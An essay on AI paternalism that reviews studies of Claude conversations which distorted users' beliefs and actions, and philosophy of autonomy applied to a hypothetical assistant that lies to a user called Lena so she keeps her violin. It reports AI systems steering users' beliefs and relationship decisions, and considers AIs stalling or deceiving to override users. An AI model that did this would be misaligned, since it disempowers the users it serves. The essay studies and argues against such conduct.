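
The largest body of evidence on actual influence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

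They ran into the identification problem, because you usually can't tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values are. So they mainly measured whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and even less often for value judgments and actions. But if a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. The rate also depended heavily on the subject. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one kind of potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

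Lena's conversation could easily belong to the riskier group. In one pattern the researchers describe, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users had usually asked for a verdict, and they seemed to accept it. If Lena's assistant did this and she then said she wanted to leave her partner, it would be judging her interests by a wish it had helped to create, though she might still be right to leave.

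The researchers looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Looking for regret is also a poor way to detect the most successful influence, because people who are still convinced see nothing to regret.

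User ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs, while those with signs of regretted actions got one less often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer less, and some people may simply want to defer. They also used a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer to choose between possible replies. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. On this evidence, training on people's approval doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

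### Revising wishes while training an agent

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people form their wishes. They asked 15 people aged 40 and over to train an AI agent that might one day speak for them in hospital. Participants told the agent what they valued and then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, starting with a treatable infection and ending with only weeks left to live. For each situation, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation, and gave it feedback.

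Nine of the 15 revised at least one of their stated preferences. These changes often followed a new situation, and some participants used them to steer the agent, so they were not simply a case of an AI rewriting people's wishes. One woman lowered her ratings for how much pain and cost she would accept for a longer life from 5 to 1 after imagining long-term dependence in a nursing home. She may have learned something about what she wanted, as people do when they think hard about a question for the first time.

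The study also contains a clearer sign of influence. Participants made each choice before they saw the agent's recommendation. In 9 of the 75 decisions, the agent recommended the opposite and the participant then agreed with it. Sim and colleagues include these cases in their headline figure of 86.7% agreement, which the medical school in Singapore also gives for its early prototype. The agent matched 56 of the 75 first choices, or about 75%.

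The extra 12 percentage points could be due to persuasion, or the agent could have reminded people of something they cared about but had overlooked. Sim and colleagues suggest that its detailed reasoning may have helped people reflect. They could have tested this by giving some participants equally detailed reasoning for a randomly chosen recommendation. If those participants came to agree with the recommendation just as often, the agent's success would have little to do with knowing what people valued.

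### Endorsement on reflection

If every conversation affects what people want, an AI can't avoid influence by being careful. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept this and ask how to govern the influence. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to broad values. They think all of these change over time and form partly through interaction with other people and technology. Among other things, they want any change in a person's values to be "reflectively endorsed", meaning roughly that the person approves of it after thinking it over.

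This would often separate the two stories about Lena. A year after joining the ensemble, she could be glad of how the assistant had encouraged her. A year into the videos, she might score her evenings at 9 and still wish she spent them differently, like an addicted smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. The scores in Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent that wish, since they rate what happens to a person and not the change from one set of tastes to another.

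Whatever changes a person's wants can also change what she approves of. In Enoch's example, a woman starves herself for her husband and approves of doing so at every level. The Claude users who still believed their conspiracy theories would probably have approved of how they came to believe them, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Asking people for their approval can also affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. They conclude that asking about a preference helps to form it. An AI that chose when to ask Lena and how to phrase the question could therefore make her more likely to approve.

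Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to rest on accurate beliefs and to be protected from manipulation. A stronger test might borrow from Colburn's idea of covert influence. Someone other than the assistant would tell Lena exactly what it had said to her and why, and ask for her opinion after she had spent a few months without it. If she was still glad of the change, that would be fairly good but not conclusive evidence that it was her own, since a person can understand how someone shaped her and still approve only because the shaping worked so well. To object in such a case, we would need a standard other than her approval, such as Enoch's idea of injustice or Nussbaum's list of what people have a right to.

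### False alarms

Suppose that researchers agree on which wishes are distorted and build an AI that can usually recognize them. It could still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Imagine that 50 of every 1,000 wishes are distorted, and that the detector is right 90% of the time about distorted wishes and 90% of the time about sound ones:

| | Flagged as distorted | Not flagged | Total |
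|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted wishes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound wishes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 140 wishes, and only 45 of them are distorted:

> 45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32%

About two in three of the people the detector flags know what they want, because sound wishes are so much more common than unsound ones. Wrongly flagging 10% of the 950 sound wishes produces 95 flags, while correctly flagging 90% of the other 50 produces 45. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 950 of the 1,000 wishes, compared with 900 for this one, but it would be useless to the 50 people who need help.

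The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common distorted wishes are. If only one wish in 1,000 were distorted, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. If half the wishes were distorted, as they might be among people who have just left a controlling relationship, 90% of the flags would be correct. So an AI that knows something about a person's situation can do much better than one that treats everybody alike. A more accurate detector would also do better. If it classified 99% of both distorted and undistorted wishes correctly, about 84% of the flags in the original example would be correct.

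Another remedy is to run a second detector on the 140 flagged wishes. If it were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would confirm about 40 of the distorted wishes and about 10 of the sound ones. Four in five of the remaining flags would then be correct, although the two detectors together would miss about 10 of the 50 distorted wishes. But their mistakes are likely to be related if both detectors read the same messages and were trained on similar data. A better second check would use different evidence, such as what Lena says when she learns about the ensemble.

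The 90% figure is an assumption, and it isn't clear how anyone could measure the true one. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers against human ratings. Their first, rough filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem or risk factor. The main classifier came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. These are sensible checks on whether an AI applies a definition as people would, but they can't show whether the raters were right about the users, whose values the raters couldn't observe either.

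A detector's mistakes would probably fall disproportionately on people whose lives seem strange to whoever supplied its training examples. Khader's example of a woman who eats last to keep her in-laws' goodwill fits the pattern of an adaptive preference almost perfectly, so a detector could easily flag her. If she then explained that she knew exactly what she was doing, a second detector trained on the same examples might treat her explanation as further evidence of an adaptive preference.

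## Whether knowing someone's good gives a right to override them

Suppose an AI never made such mistakes. Lena has heard about the ensemble and still wants to sell her violin, but her assistant knows she would be better off keeping it. It could falsely tell her that it has listed the violin. In a year she would be playing every Tuesday and glad that no buyer had turned up. To justify the lie, the assistant would need a reason why knowing her good entitles it to act against her stated wish.

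### Carrying out a person's real will

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercing people for their own good. She argues that people are often bad at choosing the means to their ends, and that governments should sometimes step in, for example by banning cigarettes. She doesn't want governments to choose people's ends. If smokers care more about a long life than about smoking, a ban helps them get what they already want. She also requires that a ban work and do more good than harm.

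Conly's argument would apply if Lena wanted money and was about to sell the violin for a tenth of its value. But if Lena no longer wants music, she isn't making a mistake about means, and Conly's argument gives nobody a reason to stop her.

A more ambitious view, internal paternalism, would let others correct people's ends too, but only by the values those people would have if they were truer to themselves or thought more coherently. This rules out giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness on the grounds that most of society thinks his religion is wrong, because that would be judging him by other people's values.

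In one case, Mr R., a father of three, has broken his neck in a riding accident and will need a ventilator for life. He understands his situation and asks his doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, while discussing this kind of accident, he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A junior doctor might want to refuse his request on the grounds that he is not himself after the trauma. What he told his wife is evidence of long-held values. His present wishes may also conflict, for example if he says he most wants to see his son get married next year. On one view, refusing him is easier to justify if he could come to agree by thinking it over. But if he talks it through for a long time and still wants to die, the doctors should accept that he means it.

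Another argument for the same conclusion appeals to hypothetical consent, which people haven't given but would give in other circumstances. Doctors give blood to an unconscious stranger partly because she would surely agree if she were awake. Critics object that hypothetical consent isn't consent, because nobody gave it. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) compares appealing to it to telling a thirsty man that there would have been water if things had been different. But he thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters.

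Enoch's main evidence is a comparison of two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion. One is a committed Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids it. The other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling. The believer identifies with her faith, so acting against it would be a kind of assault on who she is, while the frightened patient may regard his fear as something to get over. Enoch concludes that we can sometimes respect people by treating them as they would want if their deep commitments were guiding them. This protects the value of nonalienation, which people have when their lives fit those commitments.

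A second objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. If the stranger would agree to the transfusion because she wants to finish writing a book, that wish seems to be reason enough to save her. Enoch replies that she might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death or duty to her family, and that the doctor doesn't need to know which. The treatment may be permissible because she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

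Someone could combine these ideas into an argument for stopping Lena's sale:

1. What is good for Lena is what a fully informed Lena would want for her.
2. A fully informed Lena would want her to keep the violin.
3. What a fully informed Lena would want is what Lena really wants.
4. Nobody overrides a person by doing what she really wants.
5. So the assistant doesn't override Lena by secretly failing to list the violin.

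This argument is tempting because it makes interfering with someone seem like a way of obeying them. Conly wouldn't need it, because she openly defends coercion, and Enoch would reject it.

### Berlin's warning

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin attacked the claim that coercing people for their own good isn't coercion because their real selves have agreed to it. He accepted that coercion may sometimes benefit people, but he called this claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. Rulers who believe it can ignore everything their subjects say and still claim to be setting them free.

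Berlin warns against the idea that what a fully informed Lena would want is what she really wants. If the assistant accepts that idea, it will think that it isn't overriding her and so has nothing to justify. His warning doesn't count against Conly's position, because she admits that a smoking ban overrides smokers and argues that it is worth it.

The idea that a person's deep commitments are his real will can have odd implications, as one of Enoch's variations shows. A man as committed to Christian Science as anyone gives in when he is about to die and asks for a blood transfusion. If his deep commitments were his real will, the doctors would be carrying it out by letting him die while he begged for blood. Enoch thinks they clearly should treat him, though he isn't sure that respect for the man's decision fully explains why. They may also be right to treat him because he has good reasons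 to live.

Internal paternalists have a partial answer to Berlin, because they give special weight to values that people could come to recognize as their own on reflection. That would rule out a government's claim to speak for a real self that its citizens could never recognize. But someone has to judge when a person has reflected for long enough, and a doctor who didn't want to accept Mr R.'s decision could keep telling him to take another month.

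### What an informed-desire theory leaves open

On Railton's theory, the best outcome for Lena is the one that Lena-Plus, her fully informed self, would want her to want. The theory doesn't settle whether her assistant, her sister or a stranger may bring that outcome about.

Lena-Plus might also object to the lie about the listing. A woman can hope that her brother leaves his job without wanting anyone to get him fired. Enoch mentions a similar example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want others to do, given that the actual person has refused. If the person has refused sex, the adviser would very plausibly want others to respect the refusal, because having the final say about sex is one of the things people care about most.

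This still permits some kinds of overriding. If a man were about to drink poison that he thought was water, his ideal adviser would probably want someone to knock the glass out of his hand. But an AI acting in Lena-Plus's name has to know what she thinks of the method as well as the result.

Some goods also depend on people choosing them. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, if the person's own values and choices have shaped it. Suppose a year in the ensemble would be worth 8 out of 10 to Lena if she chose it but 3 if someone had tricked her into it, and a year after freely selling the violin would be worth 5. The assistant would be right that the best life open to her includes the ensemble, but if it tricked her into joining, she would get a year worth 3 instead of the year worth 5 she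 would have had after selling the violin.

Other goods depend much less on choice. Food nourishes people whether or not they chose it, and a seat belt protects people just as well when they resent wearing it. If overriding people were wrong only because it spoils the benefit, there would be no objection to forcing them to wear seat belts.

We also shouldn't defend people's choices by saying that choosing something makes it good for them. *Respect for autonomy (2016)* argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good. It considers a diabetic who autonomously decides not to take insulin. Some people think that insulin is then no longer in his interest, but if he can be mistaken about that, anyone who thinks it is wrong to inject him against his will needs a reason that still applies when he is mistaken.

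### The case for the last word

Estlund asks experts who want to rule what makes them boss. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he explains that the question isn't rhetorical and that some people can answer it. But "I know best" isn't enough. He argues in another Cato Unbound post that if being right gave people authority, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether they were correct. He thinks expertise can justify political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, can accept the claim to expertise.

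In a discussion of politics, Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that the doctor's expertise is a good reason for the patient to give it. He thinks people can sometimes come under an authority they wrongly refuse to accept, such as a fair jury system, but he doesn't extend this to coercion or other invasive acts. So even if Lena were wrong to reject the assistant's advice, his argument wouldn't justify the assistant in deceiving her.

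Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He requires that people would act on their reasons better by following the authority. He also sets an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would happily let an expert choose their dose of an antibiotic, but they might want to choose their own husband or wife even if an AI would choose better. The condition doesn't specify which matters people should decide for themselves, and someone could argue that a violin isn't important enough to be one of them. The reply is that Lena's choice about the violin is also a choice about whether music will be part of her life.

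In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) asks what it means to respect someone's decision. In his example, a patient named Bob needs an operation to insert a feeding tube, but he understands the risks and benefits and refuses. His doctor might weigh his refusal against everything else that affects his welfare, conclude that losing control over his own body would be bad for him, and tell him she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob would get what he asked for, but he could fairly object that the decision wasn't hers to make.

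Groll says this doctor treats Bob's will as substantially decisive, which means that it tips the balance in her calculation of his good but is only one part of it. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, which means that his refusal settles the matter whatever she thinks is good for him. An AI could easily make the same mistake. If Lena's assistant lists the violin because it has calculated that a feeling of control will do her good, it is obeying her only as long as the calculation gives that result.

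Groll contrasts decisions with beliefs. If a surgeon knows that a claim is false, hearing someone else make it gives him no reason to believe it. But if he knows that Bob's refusal of an operation will do Bob no good, the refusal can still be enough reason not to operate. So an AI could be entitled to disbelieve Lena's claim that selling is best for her and still be bound by her decision to sell.

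Enoch calls this sovereignty over a matter, and he treats it as a different part of autonomy from nonalienation. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though his deepest commitments don't concern salt. This is true even if he would have declined the salt had he thought about his blood pressure, because the decision is his and he has made it.

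The distinction explains why hypothetical consent seems useful in some cases and absurd in others. It can show that an act fits a person's commitments, but it can't stand in for a decision that the person was entitled to make. Enoch applies this to five patients who need a transfusion:

| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, refuses because of her faith | Yes | Yes |
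| Conscious, refuses because he fears needles | Yes | No |
| Unconscious, would refuse because of her faith | Not in the same way | Yes |
| Unconscious, would refuse because he fears needles | Not in the same way | No |
| Unconscious, would agree | Not in the same way | No |

Sovereignty can allow for a little idealization. If a composer has plainly written a wrong note, correcting it may respect her decision about how the piece should go. But if she says the note is right, someone who changes it can't claim to be following her decision. Similarly, an assistant could correct Lena's asking price if she had left off a zero, but not if she said she meant it.

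The distinction also helps with milder interference. *How nudging upsets autonomy* argues that a nudge needn't violate either sovereignty or nonalienation, but cuts the link between them. If the assistant kept showing Lena the ensemble's advertisement until she joined, she would have made the final choice and might have ended up with a life that suits her. But it would suit her because of the assistant's good steering rather than her own judgment.

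Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026) offers an explanation of why people's sovereignty extends to their own welfare. According to LSE's summary, his central idea is that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. A neighbour who borrows Lena's car without asking wrongs her even if he returns it with a full tank. On Parry's view, the assistant wrongs her in a similar way if it uses her future happiness as its reason for acting after she has told it not to.

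This explanation is attractive because it doesn't depend on Lena being right. But property rights have limits. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin to survive. A right over one's own good might also give way when the stakes are high enough.

### How strong the last word is

Groll admits he hasn't explained why it is wrong to interfere with someone who really is about to choose badly. He calls this a hard question and thinks answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. Conly would say such interference may not be wrong if the benefit is large enough.

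Groll's view depends on competent adults having a right to be the only ones who act purely for their own good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights (2022)* argues that they have no such right. *Paternalism and Exclusion* criticizes a strategy shared by Groll, Enoch and Parry, who all try to show that something about a person's position rules out acting for her benefit. It does seem strange for a large benefit to count for nothing. A friend who lied to stop Lena from ruining her life would have a better excuse than one who lied about a haircut.

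Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, thinks that paternalism is always objectionable because it puts someone else's judgment in place of the person's own, but that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it. The more deeply the act intrudes, the larger the benefit must be. In one of his examples, a woman encourages a friend to be thrifty by insisting on no birthday presents. In another, someone secretly disables the pop-up advertisements on the friend's computer that feed his compulsive spending. Both want him to save money, but Cholbi thinks the second interferes more with his agency and needs a better justification.

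Grill also takes a middle position in *Respect for what?*. He thinks that respecting people means respecting both what they choose and what they prefer, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Lena's informed preferences could then count against her choice, but her choice would still count. This view would be harder for an AI to follow than a strict ban on paternalism, because the AI would have to weigh preferences against choices. However, a strict ban seems wrong in extreme cases. For ordinary decisions about one's own life, including Lena's, the two positions will usually agree.

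### People who cannot decide

Nearly everyone accepts that others may decide for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves. Groll's second patient, Carl, needs the same operation as Bob and also refuses it. But Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and thinks his doctor is part of a conspiracy. He has never been competent to make medical decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. Unlike Bob's refusal, Carl's can't settle whether the doctor may operate.

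Groll thinks Carl's refusal still counts. Forcing an operation on Carl could traumatize him, and some treatments, such as dialysis, need a patient's continuing cooperation. Having some influence over his own life may also be good for him in itself. So the person who decides for Carl may respect his refusal, but she does so because she judges it better for him.

Philosophers disagree more about people who used to be competent. Ronald Dworkin gave priority to what people with dementia had wanted before they became ill. Rebecca Dresser replied that it can be right to set aside a patient's earlier instructions if the patient now gets reasonable pleasure from life. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease are still competent to decide about some parts of their lives. If Jaworska is right, an AI can't tell from a diagnosis alone whether someone has the right to decide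 about selling a violin.

Evidence that someone lacks capacity has to show that they can't understand or weigh this particular decision. A bad choice isn't enough, because Bob's refusal may be just as bad for him as Carl's. If an AI treated Lena's wish to sell as proof that she couldn't think clearly, it would take away her right to make mistakes. Even if she did lack capacity, it wouldn't follow that the AI should decide for her, because her family or a court might have a much better claim.

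### Wishes that someone else produced

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Manipulation is therefore one of the better grounds for interfering with a person's choice. Soft paternalists allow interference when manipulation makes the choice substantially non-voluntary, and Enoch's injustice criterion also weakens the usual reason against interfering.

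Suppose a caller tells a retired man that his grandson is in jail, and the man asks his AI assistant to send his savings to a lawyer. The caller is a fraudster and the grandson is at home. The man wants to help his grandson, and sending the money won't do that. His case is like Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, whom others may hold back if there is no time to warn him. The assistant has time to warn the retired man, so it should first tell him to phone his grandson. If the caller has frightened him so badly that he won't, most of these positions would allow the assistant to delay the payment briefly. Conly would allow it because the payment defeats the man's own purpose, and Groll might if the man is too frightened to use his judgment.

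The evidence in his case is about the fraud, which the assistant can check without guessing at his deepest values. Lena's partner may have influenced her too, but he hasn't told her anything that the assistant can disprove. The assistant would have to show that he manipulated her and that this is why she wants to sell. A detector that sorts wishes into sound and distorted ones wouldn't be enough, since most of its alarms could be false. Even good evidence might show only that her decision is less autonomous than it looks. Enoch would still ask whether she is entitled to the final say.

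### Choices that nobody can undo

Irreversible choices seem to call for more interference, because the person can't correct a mistake. Mill thought nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, since he would be giving up the freedom that a right to choose protects. Few irreversible choices are like that. People have children, convert to a religion and refuse life-saving treatment, and most of us think these decisions are theirs because so much depends on them.

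Irreversibility is better used to justify checking a person's decision before it is carried out. Mill's man on the bridge may not know the bridge is unsafe, and stopping him for a minute is the only way to find out. If he knows and the danger isn't certain, Mill would only warn him. The same reasoning supports giving Mr R. time to recover from the shock of his accident before anyone disconnects his ventilator. On Cholbi's view, a short and open delay intrudes much less than a permanent refusal, so a smaller benefit can justify it.

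Groll and Parry could accept a delay that helps others find out what a person has decided. It would be different if Lena had confirmed her decision and the assistant kept stalling to make her give up. To justify a pause, the assistant would need evidence that the sale was permanent and that her decision wasn't settled, for instance because she had changed her mind twice that week. The case for a pause would be weaker if the buyer might sell the violin back, and stronger if the violin was inherited and going to a collector overseas.

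### Asking others to overrule you

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them and drowning, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, even if he begs. When they ignore his pleas, they override his present wish on his earlier orders. Cholbi thinks that such consent removes the paternalism, since the sailors aren't replacing his judgment with their own. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines paternalism so that acting against a person's earlier commitment can also count. On that definition, a sailor who untied Ulysses for his own good might be acting paternalistically.

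The Sirens' song takes away Ulysses' judgment, which makes his case fairly easy. A case where someone is competent when making both decisions is harder. A woman gives a friend her cigarettes and says, "Don't give these back, whatever I say." The next evening she calmly asks for them. Sovereignty requires the friend to follow her decision, but she has made two that conflict. Always following the later decision would make it impossible for people to bind themselves, while always following the earlier one would stop them from changing their minds. She could avoid the problem by saying in advance how she may cancel the arrangement, for example by asking again after two days.

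Even philosophers who insist that the person herself has the last word can allow this kind of overruling, because the authority comes from her. But there must be clear evidence of what she agreed to. An AI should be able to point to an instruction that she gave freely, in her own words, and that covers the present situation. A general request to do whatever is best for her would be much too vague, and a line in the terms of service that she never read wouldn't show that she agreed.

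### A doctor, a friend and an AI

A doctor who operated on Bob against his will could be sued and lose her licence. An AI has no licence, and although its maker may be liable, users often can't tell whether the AI refused a request for their own good, because of a company rule or because of a fault. Unlike a friend, an AI can keep an exact record of what it did and why, but this only helps if the user or an independent body can read it.

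Not every refusal is an attempt to override someone. Groll describes an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' own good, although they all object. He thinks this is wrong because she is treating their judgment as something for her to correct. If she had banned trans fats to save money, she might have done nothing wrong. Likewise, an AI company might decline to list violin bows with ivory fittings because selling them could be illegal. That would stop Lena from using the assistant to sell such a bow, without anyone claiming to know her good better than she does.

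Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, argue that paternalism is no less wrong from a friend or spouse than from a stranger, though people often forgive it more readily. They reject several reasons for thinking otherwise, including that intimates know each other better, share projects and are vulnerable to each other. If their argument holds, an AI couldn't gain a right to overrule Lena by reading years of her messages. Even if intimacy did make paternalism less wrong, an AI might not count as an intimate, because it knows a lot about her without sharing her life or having much to lose if it hurts her.

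A friend can also make mistakes about only a few people. Suppose an AI handles ten million personal decisions a year, overrides the user in 1% of them, and is right in nine out of ten of those cases. It would still wrongly override users 10,000 times a year. If its mistakes came from a single idea of a good life, such as that people should keep up their old talents, it would push all of those users in the same direction. Enoch observes that a dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he warns that we may not want the state to diagnose those commitments. A company whose assistant advises millions of people looks more like a state than a friend in this respect.

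Whether the person can leave also matters. If Lena's assistant openly refuses to list the violin, she loses an hour, because she can use another assistant or write the advertisement herself. The refusal would be much more serious if the assistant controlled her accounts, or if every other assistant ran on the same model and refused too. Lying about the listing would also take away her chance to leave, because she wouldn't know she had a reason to.

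### Whether the assistant may stop the sale

Conly's argument doesn't support the lie to Lena. Lena knows about the ensemble and, as far as anyone can tell, selling the violin is a good way to get what she now wants. Conly was also defending laws that apply to everyone and that citizens can see and campaign against, not secret interference with one person.

An internal paternalist could make more use of Lena's old message about coming home from rehearsal too happy to sleep, which is the same kind of evidence as Mr R.'s words to his wife. The message would be a good reason to ask her to think again. But the lie would leave her waiting for a buyer instead of thinking about whether she still wants to play. If she reads the message, thinks about it for a month and still wants to sell, the internal paternalist has to take seriously that this is what she values now.

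Groll, Enoch and Parry would object to the lie even if the assistant had read her deepest values correctly. The violin is hers, she can understand the choice, and what happens to the violin mostly affects her own life. Raz would probably agree that here it is more important for her to decide for herself than to decide well. On Cholbi's view, a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh her right to decide, but lying to her is a serious intrusion, and a year of happier Tuesdays doesn't seem enough to justify it.

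Small changes to the facts could change the answer. If Lena's partner had taken her phone and typed the request himself, the assistant wouldn't be overriding her by ignoring it, because she would have made no decision. If she had told it last spring to make her wait a week whenever she asked to sell the violin after an argument with him, it could delay the listing that long on her authority. After that, it would have to list the violin if she still wanted it to, even if it was certain she would regret it.

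## What an AI adviser should do when a wish looks doubtful

Even if Lena has the last word, the assistant still has to decide what to tell her first. It could write the listing without comment, mention the ensemble, ask about her partner or argue that she is making a mistake. Its developers have to choose a policy that will also apply to millions of other people, usually without knowing whose wishes have adapted.

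### Norms that fit the assistant's role

Developers mostly train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, which the systems infer from what people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the most common model treats people as rational but noisy. The more an option is worth to someone, the more likely they are to choose it:

> P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

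P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is how much they can expect to gain from it by their own values, and β measures how reliably they choose the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best one.

Suppose selling the violin is worth 2 units more to Lena than keeping it, and β is 1. The model predicts that she will choose to sell about 88% of the time. An AI that learns her preferences runs this calculation in reverse, so if she asks to sell week after week, it infers that selling is worth more to her. The model assumes that her mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out over many choices. But her partner's mockery pushes all her choices the same way, so hearing from her more often would only make the AI more confident that she doesn't value the violin.

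Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences change over time, and that people construct them from deeper reasons and values. They conclude that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms. An AI with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

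This has the advantage that the assistant doesn't have to work out what Lena truly wants. A good pharmacist warns a customer that two medicines interact, and doesn't need a theory of the customer's well-being to do so. Likewise, telling Lena about a paid place nearby seems part of a good assistant's job. If she were using an auction site's listing tool, the norms might require only an accurate description and a fair price.

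However, the people with the most power could end up writing the norms. The brick kiln where Jayamma worked had norms too, and they denied women promotion. AI companies and second-hand dealers could take part in a negotiation about assistants much more easily than women in Lena's position could. Existing roles also conflict on what to do once a person has rejected advice. A shop assistant should drop the subject, but a friend might bring it up again next week.

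### Questions in place of steering

Another approach is to reason with the person about the wish. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers personalized AI advisers meant to help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model both the user as they are now and the person they would like to become, and its advice would aim to help them become more like that person.

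The difficulty comes when the user rejects the adviser's picture of them. In Lang's example, someone who wanted to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds them of their aspiration, and they reply that they don't hold those values. The adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, they may have changed, or they may still hold the values and be denying it because the values are hard to live up to. An adviser that always accepts the user's latest account will go along with excuses, but one that always holds them to their original values won't let them grow. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

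He suggests that a user who says she "never" held a value is probably pointing out a mistake in the adviser's model, while a user who says she "no longer" holds it has probably changed. This can only be a first clue. Lena says she "never" much cared for music, but her old message shows that she did, so the adviser's model wasn't mistaken.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and can question the other's. The adviser can compare what the user has said and done over many years, while she knows how things feel and what is going on in her life. With Lena, the adviser might begin by asking whether she used to enjoy playing, and show her the old message if she says no. It could then ask how the message makes her feel, what changed and when, and whether she has ever lost interest in something and later gone back to it. If she says she stopped because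 her partner laughed at her, it might ask whether she would still want to stop if nobody laughed. She could ask why a message from six years ago should count for more than what she says today, and the adviser would have to give her a reason.

Afterwards, the adviser would revise its picture of Lena or, if the evidence was unclear, leave it unchanged for now. Lang doesn't want the adviser to veto choices or coerce anyone. The adviser can decline to record that Lena's values have changed, but she can still sell the violin.

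Lang would have the adviser ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. This makes sense for someone who renounces a lifelong value in the middle of an argument. But adaptation is often gradual. If Lena slowly lost interest in music, the adviser might not question each small change much. If she then suddenly decided to leave her partner and move to a city with an orchestra, it would ask her to explain herself at length. The adviser could reduce this bias by comparing her present interests and values with those she had several years ago as well as last month. That wouldn't help Jayamma, though. Co-reasoning involves looking for gaps between people's values, aspirations and behaviour, and she has no such gap because she never aspired to equal pay.

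Lang also worries that users will believe what an AI tells them about themselves because it seems to know more than they do, and will then change to match the description. He thinks isolated people are at particular risk, and Lena may be one of them. For users with no strong opinion about how much they want an AI to influence them, he suggests that the adviser use only plain text and factual claims, worded to bias users as little as possible.

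Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more concerned with the effects of AI systems guiding a whole society. As life gets more complicated, people without AI help may be unable to act effectively, but people who let an AI frame their choices may end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks nudging people towards better choices, as Sunstein recommends, leads to the second problem when AI does it on a large scale.

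Sunstein defends nudges partly on the ground that every choice comes in some frame, so someone may as well choose a good one. Koralus replies that many old cities grew up without a planner. The fact that a choice always has some frame doesn't show that anyone has to design it. He adds that many ways of framing a choice make no noticeable difference, and that some framing effects fade with experience. (If framing effects are that limited, AI nudging may be less dangerous than he fears, unless an AI that knows someone well can find the few frames that work on them.)

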